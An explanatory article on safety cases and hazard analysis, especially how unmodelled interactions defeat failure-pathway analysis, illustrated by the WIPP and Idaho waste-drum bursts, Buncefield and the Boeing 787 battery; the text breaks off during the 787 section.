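# Safety cases, assumed failure pathways and unmodelled interactions

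## What a safety case is and how it uses failure pathways

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. This closely follows the definition in UK Defence Standard 00-56, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites as widely used. The system can be an aircraft, a chemical plant, a railway or a block of flats, and a good case covers the people who run it as well as the equipment.

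A safety case contains claims, evidence, an argument and stated assumptions. The claims range from a broad one at the top ("this store can hold plutonium powder safely") to narrow ones ("sprinklers will put out a fire before it reaches the powder"). Test results, calculations and inspection records serve as evidence for the narrow claims. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, such as why a sprinkler test in an empty room is relevant to a full one. The assumptions are the conditions under which that reasoning holds, such as a limit on the amount of powder in the store. The evidence makes a claim probable but does not prove it, so a case that looks complete can still be wrong.

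Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. According to Habli and colleagues, the railways followed after the King's Cross fire (1987) and the Clapham derailment (1988), offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion (1988), and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes a marked shift in Europe from requiring operators to comply with detailed codes to making developers and operators argue that the risk is acceptable. Most conditions in British nuclear licences still set goals and leave the means to the operator, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) reports that ONR has replaced two older guides for its inspectors with a single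 one, as part of an effort to make safety cases practical working documents again.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have also begun to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, but argues that this work concentrates on the decision to release a model and neglects the rest of the model's life cycle.

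A risk assessment is narrower than a safety case, estimating only how likely various harms are and how bad they would be. A safety case is an argument, with those estimates as evidence, that the risk is low enough, that the safeguards exist, and that somebody will keep the assumptions true from design to decommissioning. If the risk assessment leaves out an accident, the safety case will miss it too. Whether writing safety cases makes plants safer is unsettled. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopt them on face validity and that critics find little robust evidence of their effect.

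### From hazards to failure pathways

American nuclear sites do similar work in a "documented safety analysis". Federal rules require one for Department of Energy (DOE) nuclear facilities above a low hazard threshold, and DOE's (2014) standard for facilities other than reactors sets out the steps in detail. However, DOE (2026) acknowledges that many existing facilities still use the 1994 version of the standard, and staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal oversight body, reported in *Implementation of Department of Energy Standard 3009-2014* (2025) that sites had not widely adopted the 2014 version.

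The work starts with hazards, the potential sources of harm. A team that includes safety analysts, engineers and operators records the quantity, form and location of every hazardous material and energy source, using the largest amounts the facility could hold. The team then sets aside ordinary workplace dangers, such as hot surfaces and falling objects, unless one could start a larger accident, as faulty wiring might start a fire. It also screens out chemicals that pose little danger on their own. Under DOE's rules, analysts must still consider whether a screened-out chemical could set off or worsen a radioactive release, and should look at its incompatibility with other chemicals. The method therefore includes a check for interactions between substances, but whether the team finds them depends on what its members know and what is recorded in the inventory.

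Next the team traces failure pathways, the sequences of events that lead from normal operation to harm. DOE accepts a "what-if" checklist for simple operations. For chemical processing it recommends more elaborate techniques, such as a hazard and operability study or a failure modes and effects analysis. The first examines what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value, and the second examines the ways each component can fail. Fault trees and event trees are for special situations that need detailed analysis.

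A fault tree begins with an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Every cause must occur at an AND gate, while one is enough at an OR gate. An event tree begins with an event that starts an accident and works forwards, branching at each safeguard depending on whether it works. In an invented example, a store has a heated tank of solvent near five cans of plutonium oxide powder. A cut-out should switch the heater off if the solvent gets too hot. The example assumes that overheated solvent always catches fire.

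```
FAULT TREE: how the fire starts

Solvent fire (0.003 a year)
  AND
  |-- Heater sticks on (0.1 a year)
  |-- Cut-out fails (0.03)
        OR
        |-- Thermometer reads low (0.02)
        |-- Relay sticks (0.01)

EVENT TREE: what follows the fire

Solvent fire (0.003 a year)
  |-- Sprinklers work (0.9) ....... no release, 0.0027 a year
  |-- Sprinklers fail (0.1)
        |-- Filter holds (0.99) ... small release, 0.0003 a year
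        |-- Filter fails (0.01) ... larger release, 0.000003 a year
```

Small probabilities add at an OR gate and multiply at an AND gate, and the event tree multiplies them along each branch. Multiplying the separate failure rates is correct only if one failure doesn't make the other more likely. Suppose that one heater failure in ten comes from a power surge that also welds the relay shut. The fire would then happen about once in 80 years, while the figure calculated from the tree is once in more than 300 years. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several safeguards fail for the same reason.

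### Choosing which accidents to analyse

A large facility can have hundreds of pathways, and analysts calculate consequences in full for only a few. For a new plant, these are the design-basis accidents, which its designers must show it can withstand. If an older facility has no adequate set of design-basis accidents, analysts choose equivalents, which DOE calls evaluation-basis accidents, from the hazard list.

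Analysts often use one accident to represent a group of similar ones. The worst of several similar fires can represent them all, provided that the same safeguards apply to each and that its conditions are at least as severe. This is a bounding analysis, a calculation whose result is meant to be at least as severe as any accident it represents. DOE illustrates the limits of the practice with four explosions. Three work in the same way and share their safeguards, so the largest can represent them. The fourth is slightly smaller but unrelated, with its own safeguards, and analysts who let the larger explosion represent it could overlook a safeguard that the facility needs. The bound therefore holds only if analysts have grouped the accidents correctly.

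DOE also restricts the grounds for dropping an accident that arises from the facility's own operations. Analysts may call it implausible if it would take many unlikely human errors with no reason or motive behind them, or if a convincing argument from physical law shows that it cannot happen. That argument may not rely on the facility's own safety features. A calculated frequency below one in a million a year is not enough. DOE's example is the "red oil" explosion, a runaway reaction between nitric acid and an organic solvent used in plutonium processing. The one-in-a-million cutoff does apply to outside events of human origin, such as an aircraft crash. The rule is a sensible guard against dismissing known accidents too easily, but it doesn't help with accidents that nobody has proposed.

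### Estimating frequency and release

Frequency estimates at these facilities are usually coarse. DOE sorts accidents into four bins: "anticipated" (more often than once in 100 years), "unlikely" (down to once in 10,000 years), "extremely unlikely" (down to once in a million years) and everything rarer. In the first pass, called "unmitigated", analysts ignore safeguards that must act to work. The invented fire therefore starts at 0.1 a year, the rate at which the heater sticks, which puts it in the "anticipated" bin. It moves to a rarer bin only when the analysts count the cut-out.

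For the release estimate, the amount of hazardous material that would escape, analysts use a formula of five factors. Its terms and much of its data come from a handbook that DOE (1994) compiled from experiments:

**release = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor**

The *material at risk* is the largest quantity of radioactive material that a given physical stress could act on, which may be the contents of one tank for a spill or everything in the building for an earthquake. The *damage ratio* is the share of that material which the accident actually affects. Either term can account for material that the accident can't affect, so analysts should keep to one convention, according to the handbook. If an explosion can affect only 400 of 1,000 grams, they may count all 1,000 grams with a damage ratio of 0.4, or 400 grams with a ratio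 of 1, but mixing the two gives a wrong answer. The *airborne release fraction* is the share of the affected material that becomes suspended in air, and the *respirable fraction* is the share of those airborne particles small enough to breathe in, commonly those of 10 micrometres or less. Safety analysts often combine these two into a single release fraction, the share of the material that they assume escapes. The *leak path factor* is the share of the escaped material that then gets outside through filters, doors and walls.

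Suppose each of the five cans in the invented store holds 200 grams and the fire heats one of them. The table compares that fire with a different accident, in which residue left in one can reacts with the powder and makes gas until the can bursts and tears the filter. All the values are made up.

| Factor | Fire heats one can | One can bursts from within |
|---|---|---|
| Material at risk | 1,000 g | 1,000 g |
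| Damage ratio | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Airborne release fraction | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Respirable fraction | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Leak path factor | 0.001 | 1 |
| **Release** | **0.00002 g** | **10 g** |

The same can of powder gives a release 500,000 times larger. The value of every factor in the formula depends on the kind of accident assumed. The material at risk depends on how far the stress reaches, and the damage ratio depends on how the containers respond to it. The airborne release fraction is defined for one set of physical stresses, and the respirable fraction depends on how finely those stresses break up the powder. A leak path factor of 0.001 assumes that the filter survives. Because the factors are multiplied together, a mistake about the kind of accident can enter the result several times.

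Some of DOE's rules narrow this gap. Analysts must set the leak path factor to 1 in the unmitigated calculation, which raises the fire's release to 0.02 grams and reduces the gap to a factor of 500. They must also use a damage ratio of 1 unless they can justify another value. The safeguards on the release fractions are weaker. The handbook's "bounding" values are meant to be reasonable upper estimates for the conditions in the experiments, many of which were small-scale, and DOE says the only definitive bound is 1. It leaves users to check that their accident falls within the range of stress that the experiments covered. Louie's *Computational Capability to Substantiate DOE-HDBK-3010 Data* reports that safety analysts across DOE's sites rely heavily on these values and look them up by accident category. An analyst who has listed only a fire will therefore use the value for a fire.

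### Selecting safeguards and stating what remains

Further calculations turn grams released into a radiation dose, using local weather records, a standard breathing rate and the toxicity of each material. The dose determines which safeguards the facility must have. If the unmitigated dose to a hypothetical person at the site boundary exceeds 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose), the facility needs safeguards of the highest grade, "safety class". If it is between 5 and 25 rem, the facility's managers should consider them. A dose above 100 rem to a worker 100 metres away calls for safeguards of the next grade down. DOE prefers prevention to mitigation, equipment to human procedures, and passive equipment such as a thick wall to active equipment such as a pump. It also wants several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on only one.

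The analysts then repeat the calculation, assuming the chosen safeguards work, to show the remaining risk. Assumptions that the result depends on, such as the 1,000-gram limit in the invented store, become formal operating limits. If no workable set of safeguards brings the calculated dose for an existing facility below 25 rem, its operator has to set out the remaining accidents with their likelihoods and doses, the main uncertainties, the safeguards considered and rejected, and the reasons for accepting the risk.

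This disclosure covers only the accidents on the list. An operator can state the residual risk of the fire very precisely, but the figure will not include the risk of the can bursting if no one thought of it.

### Three ways the analysis can be wrong

Analysts can list a pathway but give it the wrong probability. In the power surge example from the invented store, the fire was on the list, but it happens four times as often as the tree implies. Operating records can expose such errors, at least for failures that happen often enough to be counted.

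They can also list a pathway but estimate its release incorrectly. A real fire might throw more powder into the air than a small laboratory fire did. Experiments closer to the real conditions can correct the estimate, and until then a safety margin may cover the difference.

They can also fail to list the pathway at all. They then estimate no frequency or release for the bursting can and choose no safeguard with it in mind. A margin on the fire may not cover the burst, since even a hundredfold margin on the unmitigated fire gives only 2 grams, while the burst releases 10. Risk analysts use the term "completeness uncertainty" for the doubt such gaps leave in an estimate.

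An unmodelled interaction is an effect of two or more parts, substances or processes on one another that the analysis did not represent. It can cause any of these errors. The surge that disables the heater and relay together makes the estimated probability wrong. Smoke that weakens the filter would make the estimated release wrong. The residue that reacts with the powder creates a separate pathway, which is the hardest case because nothing in the existing calculation looks wrong.

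Experience in aviation suggests that safety work tends to fail at listing the hazards. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) claims that all accidents of modern aircraft came from safety requirements that did not deal with every hazard, sometimes because the hazard analysis was at fault, and that none came from a failure to check that the system met its requirements. This is a sweeping judgement by two experienced practitioners, not a count of accidents. Their example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that involved MCAS, an automatic flight-control function. By the paper's account, the developers did not deal with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor.

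The list is especially weak at covering accidents that can happen without a component failing, because a fault tree made up only of component failures has no branch for them. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), the same two engineers describe "system failures", which come from unanticipated interactions among components that each work as specified, sometimes with a component fault as the trigger. Their examples include Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Ariane 5 rocket.

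## Waste drums that burst in 2014 and 2018: chemical reactions the analyses left out

Two accidents at American nuclear facilities closely resemble the bursting can in the invented store. In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, and in April 2018 four drums blew off their lids at Idaho National Laboratory. In both cases chemicals in the waste reacted in ways the people responsible for it had not expected.

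The drums held transuranic waste, which contains plutonium, americium or other long-lived elements heavier than uranium. DOE buries this waste at WIPP in rooms mined in a thick bed of salt. The relevant safety analysis covers the years when people work at the site, and a separate assessment covers the next 10,000 years.

### From wet nitrate salts to a burst drum

Plutonium recovery in the 1970s and 1980s left Los Alamos National Laboratory with metal nitrate salts wet with nitric acid. WIPP does not accept free liquids, so the laboratory had to soak up the liquid. According to the laboratory's *LANL Assessment of WIPP incident*, the original process mixed the salts with cat litter made of zeolite, a mineral. The zeolite was also meant to keep the waste from acting as an oxidiser, a substance that helps other materials burn. Later versions of the process used wheat litter and organic neutralisers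 for the acid. *Thermal Analysis of Aged Nitric Acid-soaked Kitty Litter in TRU Waste Drums* (Hobbs, Britt and colleagues, 2023) calls the change of litter inadvertent. Confusion between the words "organic" and "inorganic" may have contributed.

Wheat litter was added to satisfy a rule about liquids, but wheat burns, so this step put a fuel in the same drum as an oxidiser. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that drum 68660, the one that burst, held about 39 kilograms of treated salts, made up of 13 kilograms of wheat litter and 26 kilograms of nitrates, mostly magnesium nitrate. Under its waste rules, WIPP relied on screening to keep such mixtures out, but this drum passed chemical compatibility screenings before shipment and was incorrectly classified as not ignitable (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2020).

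The mixture then heated itself. DOE assembled scientists from several national laboratories to work out the mechanism. The Technical Assessment Team's *Investigation of Incident at Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2015) describes a thermal runaway, in which heat from a reaction speeds the reaction up. Gas built up until it displaced the lid. Hot material came out and reacted further with the air or other things in the room. Video later showed that 17 sacks of magnesium oxide on top of the waste containers had disintegrated.

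### The leak past the filters

At 11:14 pm on 14 February, an air monitor underground detected radioactivity. The ventilation system switched automatically to filtration, which sends the exhaust air through high-efficiency filters on the surface. Nobody was underground, and 11 people were working above ground.

The Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014) reports 4.4 million alpha disintegrations a minute in an air sample from upstream of the filters and 28,000 in one from downstream. Technicians analysed both the next morning. Judging by those two samples alone, about 0.6% of the radioactivity got past the filters. It leaked through two closed dampers, valves on a path that bypasses the filters. Their design allowed a leak of up to 1,000 cubic feet of air a minute, while the filtration fan moved 60,000. Twenty-one people initially tested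 positive for low levels of internal contamination, and monitoring stations off the site picked up traces of plutonium and americium. The release stayed below the limits for workers and the public.

The dampers were weak because of the accidents WIPP's analysts had chosen to consider. They had assumed that a large underground release would come from the roof falling on the waste. They classed such a fall as "anticipated" in frequency, with high consequences for workers 100 metres away, and relied on a programme of inspecting and maintaining the roof and walls to prevent it. The remaining accidents, such as those during handling, would cause smaller releases, which did not seem to require filters with safety status.

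From 2005 the underground ventilation system was classed as safety equipment because it directed air away from the workers who placed the waste, but the filters and dampers on the surface were not. In September 2008 the site merged two sets of safety documents, and the new analysis downgraded the underground system to "balance of plant", the lowest grade. Because the dampers had no safety status, they did not have to meet the nuclear industry's ventilation code. The site later added larger fans without the scrutiny that might have removed the bypass around the filters. The air monitors were also "balance of plant". Only one was in service underground, and it raised the alarm. The control room operator disabled it 28 minutes later because it indicated a malfunction.

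These decisions are defensible if a roof fall is the only way a large release can happen. But a drum that heats itself, as in the fourth explosion in DOE's example, needs separate safeguards because roof inspections can't stop the heating. The filtration equipment, which the analysts had left without safety status, still caught most of the release they had not foreseen, because a filter catches dust whatever put it into the air.

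Later revisions shortened the list of accidents further. The investigators found that the latest revision had dropped 15 of 22 design-basis accidents without clear justification, including the roof fall in a room still receiving waste, which was dropped by mistake. DOE's local office did not notice the change. Before anyone could re-enter the mine, the investigators also presumed a familiar cause, either a roof bolt piercing a container or a partial collapse of the roof or walls, although they named gas from inside a drum as another possibility.

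### How scientists traced the cause

The Technical Assessment Team identified drum 68660 as the source because pictures of the room showed no other breached drum, and because the mix of uranium, plutonium and americium isotopes in samples taken after the accident matched the drum's recorded contents. The team also tested outside triggers, including heat from a truck fire in the mine nine days earlier and a reaction between water and the sacks of magnesium oxide. Neither its models nor its experiments supported any of them. In the laboratory, several combinations of nitrate salt, wheat litter, nitric acid and oxalate generated their own heat at temperatures below 100°C.

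The team did not claim to be certain, because it could examine the drum only by video and with a remote sampling device and could not take a new inventory of the contents. Los Alamos had also not fully documented how it treated that batch.

In *Thermoanalytical Investigation of the Reactions Causing the Transuranic Waste Drum Breach*, Scheele, McNamara and colleagues (2017) used calorimetry, the measurement of heat from a reaction, and found that undried or partly dried mixtures did not sustain a reaction until they were above 100°C. Once nitric acid and litter had dried in air, self-heating began near 30°C and led to runaway. The rooms at WIPP are only slightly cooler, at about 27°C. A test of the fresh, damp mixture could therefore have given a reassuring result for waste that became dangerous as it dried.

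Researchers at Los Alamos also tested full-size drums of non-radioactive imitation waste. Hobbs and colleagues describe one drum with an open vent that sat at 25°C for almost 94 days without igniting. A power cut then reset the heating to 61°C, and the drum ignited within three and a half days. A sealed drum, warmed from 19°C to 58°C, ignited after 74 hours. The comparison between vented and sealed drums is weak because only one drum had a fully open vent. In a second attempt, a sampling cap partly blocked the vent.

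The vent matters because Los Alamos made 313 drums of this treated waste and sent 144 of them to WIPP, yet only drum 68660 burst. Hobbs and colleagues' explanation is that gas could not get out of it. In their thermal model the reaction speeds up with both pressure and temperature:

**reaction rate = constant × (pressure ÷ reference pressure)^5.4 × e^(−c ÷ temperature) × waste remaining**

Here c is another constant, and the temperature is in kelvin. Because pressure is raised to the power of 5.4, doubling it makes the reaction about 42 times faster at the same temperature. In a vented drum the pressure term stays at 1. With the vent blocked from 3 January 2014, just after a flammability test on the drum, the model gives ignition after 36 to 62 days, depending on how easily gas moves through the waste. By the paper's count, the drum actually ignited after 44 days. With the vent open, the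 model gives no ignition.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hobbs and colleagues assumed the blockage and its starting date, and the predicted range is wide. Other results do fit their account. The model predicted the ignition time of the sealed Los Alamos drum to within 4%, and they had not used that drum to calibrate it. In small heated samples, six imitation wastes with different amounts of nitrates all started to react at about the same time, which makes it less likely that unusual contents set drum 68660 apart.

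The group has stated its conclusion with varying confidence. Hobbs, Britt and colleagues (2022) claimed to show that a restricted vent was the root cause, while the 2023 paper refers to a "possible restricted vent". In *The role of nitric acid, kitty litter, and confinement*, Hobbs, Britt and colleagues (2025) say their findings "suggest" that a blocked vent led to runaway through autocatalytic nitric acid chemistry, in which the reaction's own products speed it up. They say the accident led to more than $500 million in costs and a three-year closure.

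If this explanation is right, the accident required an interaction between the chemistry and the container. A list of incompatible substances would have included nitrates and wheat, but it would not have shown how much the outcome depended on a clear vent.

### Four drums in Idaho

Workers had recently repackaged the old waste in the four Idaho drums, with relatively little information about its composition. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's summary, the site contractor's investigation identified several reactions that may have contributed to the bursts. Uranium in the waste oxidised and gave off heat, which drove other reactions, including one between beryllium carbide and water that makes methane. Pressure then forced off the lids and spread radioactive material across the building.

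An earlier contractor at Idaho had evaluated the compatibility of the site's wastes, looking for reactions of this kind. The cited revision of that evaluation dates from October 2014, eight months after the WIPP release. Its list of chemicals included other forms of beryllium but not beryllium carbide, and the contractor excluded those other forms from further analysis because the waste held only "trace" quantities. The evaluation did identify the oxidation of uranium as a hazard, but site staff wrongly assumed that the hazard did not extend to the form of uranium in these drums. A national programme carries out a further check before waste goes to WIPP, but it had not yet checked these drums.

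The evaluation shows how an analysis can omit an interaction while including most of its parts. A small amount of beryllium may be a minor hazard on its own, but it matters more if uranium in the same drum can supply heat and the reaction produces gas in a closed space. Screening out substances one at a time removes those an analyst would need to consider together to identify that sequence.

We cannot tell from two investigations how often hazard analyses miss such reactions. DOE and its contractors examined these drums closely because they burst, and nobody has counted the drums that stayed intact despite equally neglected chemistry. Hindsight also makes the overlooked clues look more obvious than they were. There is firmer evidence for the narrower claim that a check for incompatible chemicals can miss the combination that matters. Both sites had such a check, and the drum that burst at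 WIPP had passed it.

### One drum, four release fractions

DOE found that the WIPP drum had released far more material than DOE's standards would have predicted. Its Carlsbad office, which oversees WIPP, derived a release fraction of 0.205 after the accident. Nobody calculated a release fraction for Idaho, but the release there also appears to have been larger than the standards would have predicted.

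The Safety Board's staff then looked at four facilities at Los Alamos that make or store transuranic waste. None used a release fraction of 0.205. The Plutonium Facility and the Chemistry and Metallurgy Research Facility (CMR) used 0.07, the value for powder escaping from a container that ruptures at more than 25 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. The Transuranic Waste Facility used 0.002, the value for a rupture at lower pressure. Area G, where much of the older waste is stored in fabric-covered domes, had no analysis of a violent chemical reaction with a large release. The most similar accident it had analyzed was a flash of flammable gas in a drum of combustible waste, with a release fraction of 0.00054.

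To compare these values, the staff applied them to a single drum holding the equivalent of 80 curies of plutonium-239, the most that WIPP accepts in a standard drum without extra packaging. They assumed that everything released got outside. The dose then follows from one more multiplication:

**dose = release × dilution in air × breathing rate × dose per curie inhaled**

At a release fraction of 0.07, the drum releases 80 × 0.07 = 5.6 curies. For a worker 100 metres away, the dilution value is 0.0035 seconds per cubic metre, the breathing rate is 0.00033 cubic metres per second, and each curie inhaled gives a dose of 118 million rem. Multiplying these by the 5.6 curies gives a dose of about 760 rem. The table applies the same calculation to a release fraction of 0.205, which the staff did not do.

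| Basis of the release fraction | Release fraction | Curies released | Dose to worker at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived after the WIPP accident | 0.205 | 16.4 | about 2,200 rem |
| Plutonium Facility and CMR | 0.07 | 5.6 | 760 rem |
| Transuranic Waste Facility | 0.002 | 0.16 | 22 rem |
| Area G | 0.00054 | 0.043 | 5.9 rem |

The highest value is 380 times the lowest for the same drum. The difference also determines which safeguards a facility needs, because DOE's thresholds are 100 rem for the worker and 25 rem at the site boundary. At Area G, the dose to a member of the public would be 2.3 rem with the facility's own release fraction and 300 rem with a release fraction of 0.07. At the Transuranic Waste Facility, the public dose rises from 0.94 to 33 rem.

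Much of the waste stored at Area G came from the two facilities that use 0.07, so differences in the waste do not explain the gap. The staff concluded that the different fractions were not technically defensible. Area G's safety analysts had told the staff that an accident with a release fraction of 0.07 was not credible, given what the waste contained. Yet container 69506 at Area G was believed to hold 3 kilograms of organic cat litter and 3 ounces of neutralised nitric acid containing metal nitrates, the main ingredients of the WIPP accident, although in much smaller quantities. The operator reviewed the container and decided that the existing analysis "fully bounded" the hazard.

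The figure at the Transuranic Waste Facility was low for a different reason. Its analysts assumed, as a starting condition, that the facility would follow its rule against accepting certain reactive wastes. A more violent rupture then seemed impossible, so they did not analyse one. The staff objected that DOE's standard does not normally allow a procedure to serve as a starting condition. The exceptions are typically limits on the amount of radioactive material, which operators can measure. Reactive chemistry is harder to recognise, and people filling a drum may misjudge it even when they know its contents.

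The doses in the table are deliberately extreme. Most drums at Los Alamos hold far less than 80 curies, and the calculation leaves out filters and buildings. The value of 0.205 is also based on only one drum. The staff then examined the actual inventory, excluding low-risk containers such as those filled with cement. They estimated that if a reaction with a release fraction of 0.07 occurred, about 100 of the remaining containers could each produce a public dose high enough for managers to consider safety-class controls, though they did not claim that the contents would react.

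### Assuming a reaction and searching for specific ones

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advised sites to do two kinds of analysis. In the general one, analysts assume that some violent reaction can happen in a drum, without naming the chemicals, and choose safeguards that would limit the harm. In the specific one, they systematically check each waste stream for substances that could react, ideally considering the container, air, moisture and changes with age as well. They should leave a trace chemical out of the analysis only with a technical justification.

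Assuming a reaction and searching for specific ones each make up for a weakness in the other. Analysts who assume a reaction can see the value of a filter or a stronger outer container without having thought of beryllium carbide. But this doesn't help them decide which chemicals to keep apart or which drums to move first. A search can help with those decisions. For example, evaluators preparing Los Alamos waste for WIPP found that used ion exchange resins, which absorb dissolved substances, were hazardous in nitrate form unless workers set them in cement. The laboratory usually did so, but no safety rule required it.

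Los Alamos already had general analyses, though some used a release fraction that was too low for the purpose. The Plutonium Facility and CMR had also considered the specific reaction of nitric acid with plant-based materials such as cheesecloth, and had banned the combination. But none of the four facilities had built a full search for such reactions into its safety analysis. The Safety Board suggested moving the riskier drums to better-protected places and using outer containers, lid restraints and air monitors elsewhere. It did not ask for every drum to go into a building with filtered ventilation.

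The Department of Energy (DOE) replied in March 2021 that Los Alamos was controlling the hazards adequately and consistently. DOE's *Report on the Adequacy of Los Alamos National Laboratory Transuranic Waste Hazard* (2021) argues that analysts need not consider a hazard that is absent, just as a plant without explosives need not analyse explosions. Triad, the contractor that runs three of the four facilities, knew of no other combination that both could rapidly burst a drum and needed further controls. Its staff inspected every item before packing it, and staff at the Transuranic Waste Facility checked the paperwork for every drum that arrived.

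The principle is sound, since a list of accidents that includes the physically impossible would be useless. But applying it depends on knowing what is absent, and the contractor at Idaho had also evaluated its wastes before drums burst there in 2018. Triad's position was also provisional, because it had agreed to review its waste streams again, including a recently discovered problem with fine titanium particles in filters.

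Area G's containers held decades of old waste that had not gone through the current checks, and its safety analysis did not include a rapid rupture above 25 pounds per square inch. The reply concedes that Area G's operator could not dismiss the WIPP accident as incredible, because the containers involved had come from Area G's own process lines. In December 2020 the operator formally declared that its analysis might be inadequate.

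The outcome for the suspect containers gives some support to both sides. DOE counted 91 that the Safety Board's staff had identified, 62 under Triad and 29 at Area G. Triad's records showed no incompatible chemicals in any of the 62, and WIPP had already accepted about a third of them. At Area G, 13 of the 29 were already approved for shipment. The operator put the other 16 into outer containers and moved them to a dome with air monitoring and fire protection, and later found that 13 of these had no potential for a violent reaction. As far as the records and reviews could establish, most of the precautions therefore guarded against a hazard that was not present. But the operator's wider search found 12 more containers of concern, four with nitrated resin and eight with unknown absorbents or missing histories.

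DOE was also revising its standard for transuranic waste facilities. The 2007 version did not include violent chemical reactions in the minimum set of accidents that every site must analyse. The draft described in the reply adds them and recommends release fractions for them. It also gives guidance on searching for incompatible chemicals with the method that WIPP requires, but only recommends that sites do this when they prepare their safety analyses.

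## Accidents from physical interactions: Buncefield, the Boeing 787 battery and Nimrod

The people responsible for the drums at WIPP and Idaho overlooked the chemical reactions that burst them. Analysts can also overlook physical interactions. At the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, falling petrol mixed with still air. On a Nimrod military aircraft in 2006, leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. In a Boeing 787 battery in 2013, heat spread from one cell to the next.

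### Buncefield: petrol, still air and trees

Buncefield, an oil depot in Hertfordshire, stored petrol and other fuels in large tanks. The worst case in its safety report was a pool fire, in which spilled fuel collects on the ground and burns from its surface. A pool fire is fierce but stays where the fuel is, so walls around the tanks, space between them and firefighting foam are sensible defences. According to *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1 (Volumes 1 and 2)*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, no major hazard assessment of the depot before the accident would have anticipated an explosion as severe as the one that happened.

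Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot with unleaded petrol. The tank's gauge stuck, and an independent switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, petrol spilled from vents on the roof and a low cloud of heavy vapour spread about 250 metres in all directions before it ignited. The explosion wrecked the depot. It injured 43 people and the fire burned for several days, according to CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*.

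The overflow made so much vapour because the petrol fell from a height. As it ran off the roof, it broke into drops, which have a far larger surface than a pool of the same volume, and the drops dragged air down with them. The lightest parts of the fuel, such as butane, evaporated into that air and chilled it. The cold mixture of air and vapour was heavier than the air around it, so it stayed low and spread along the ground, with almost no wind that morning to dilute it. The chilling also turned moisture in the air into mist, and HSE's *Buncefield investigation* uses images of the mist to study how the cloud spread.

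A burning gas cloud, however large, produces a strong blast only if the flame moves so fast that pressure builds up before the gas can move away. In the open, a flame usually starts slowly, but obstacles can speed it up. The flame pushes unburnt gas ahead of it, and the gas becomes turbulent as it passes around pipes or other equipment. Turbulence wrinkles the flame, which enlarges its surface, so it burns faster and pushes the gas harder still. Explosion models therefore based the expected pressure largely on how much of a cloud lay among closely packed equipment. Much of the Buncefield cloud lay over car parks, lanes and open ground, where these models predict a weak blast.

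The official investigators could not at first explain the difference. In the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report*, the board's chairman called the violence of the explosion "largely unexplained". Later research pointed to the trees and undergrowth along the lanes beside the depot, since dense branches can make gas turbulent much as pipework does. Researchers have disagreed about whether the flame then turned into a detonation or remained an ordinary flame moving unusually fast. A detonation is a shock wave that ignites gas by compressing it, and it needs no further obstacles to cross open ground.

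HSE and American safety regulators studied past accidents, and HSE's *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents* concludes that a high proportion of large vapour cloud explosions, like the one at Buncefield, happen in little or no wind. An analyst who assumes a breeze when calculating how far vapour will travel may therefore leave out the conditions in which large explosions often happen.

The unmodelled interaction at Buncefield involved the tank's height, the fuel's volatility, the calm air and the vegetation. None of these is alarming alone, and an inventory of hazards that stops at the depot's fence would omit the trees outside it. A pool fire was also a poor model for the explosion, even though both start with spilled petrol, because the walls around a tank hold back liquid but a deep layer of vapour can flow over them.

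The board at first accepted what seemed to be the common view among British experts, that the event was unprecedented. It soon learned that large clouds of petrol vapour had formed in the open elsewhere. Information about the hazard therefore existed, but it had not reached the people who assessed depots in Britain. The accident later prompted researchers to devise a method for finding such atypical scenarios in advance. Ten of the board's recommendations concerned more reliable protection against overfilling. That was a sound priority while the mechanism of the blast remained uncertain, because preventing an overflow also prevents the vapour cloud it would produce.

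### The Boeing 787 battery: one nail test and a missing fire

The Boeing 787 has two lithium-ion batteries of the same model. One supplies selected electrical equipment, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine in the tail. Each battery has eight cells containing a flammable liquid. The Japanese company GS Yuasa made the batteries for Thales, Boeing's contractor.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing's safety assessment covered two hazards. A battery venting smoke and fire would be "catastrophic", which meant it had to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A battery venting without fire would be "hazardous", with a limit of once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and required protection against overcharging. It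 assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent, without fire, and that the aircraft's ventilation could handle the smoke.

The main evidence for this assumption was a single test. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to create a short circuit. The cell heated up and gave off smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed but did not vent. GS Yuasa used a pre-production battery at the usual temperature of the aircraft's equipment bay, about 10–15°C, although the battery was allowed to operate at up to 70°C. It also did not ground the battery case, which is grounded in the aircraft. The companies told investigators they had done other nail tests, but the NTSB had no records of them to review.

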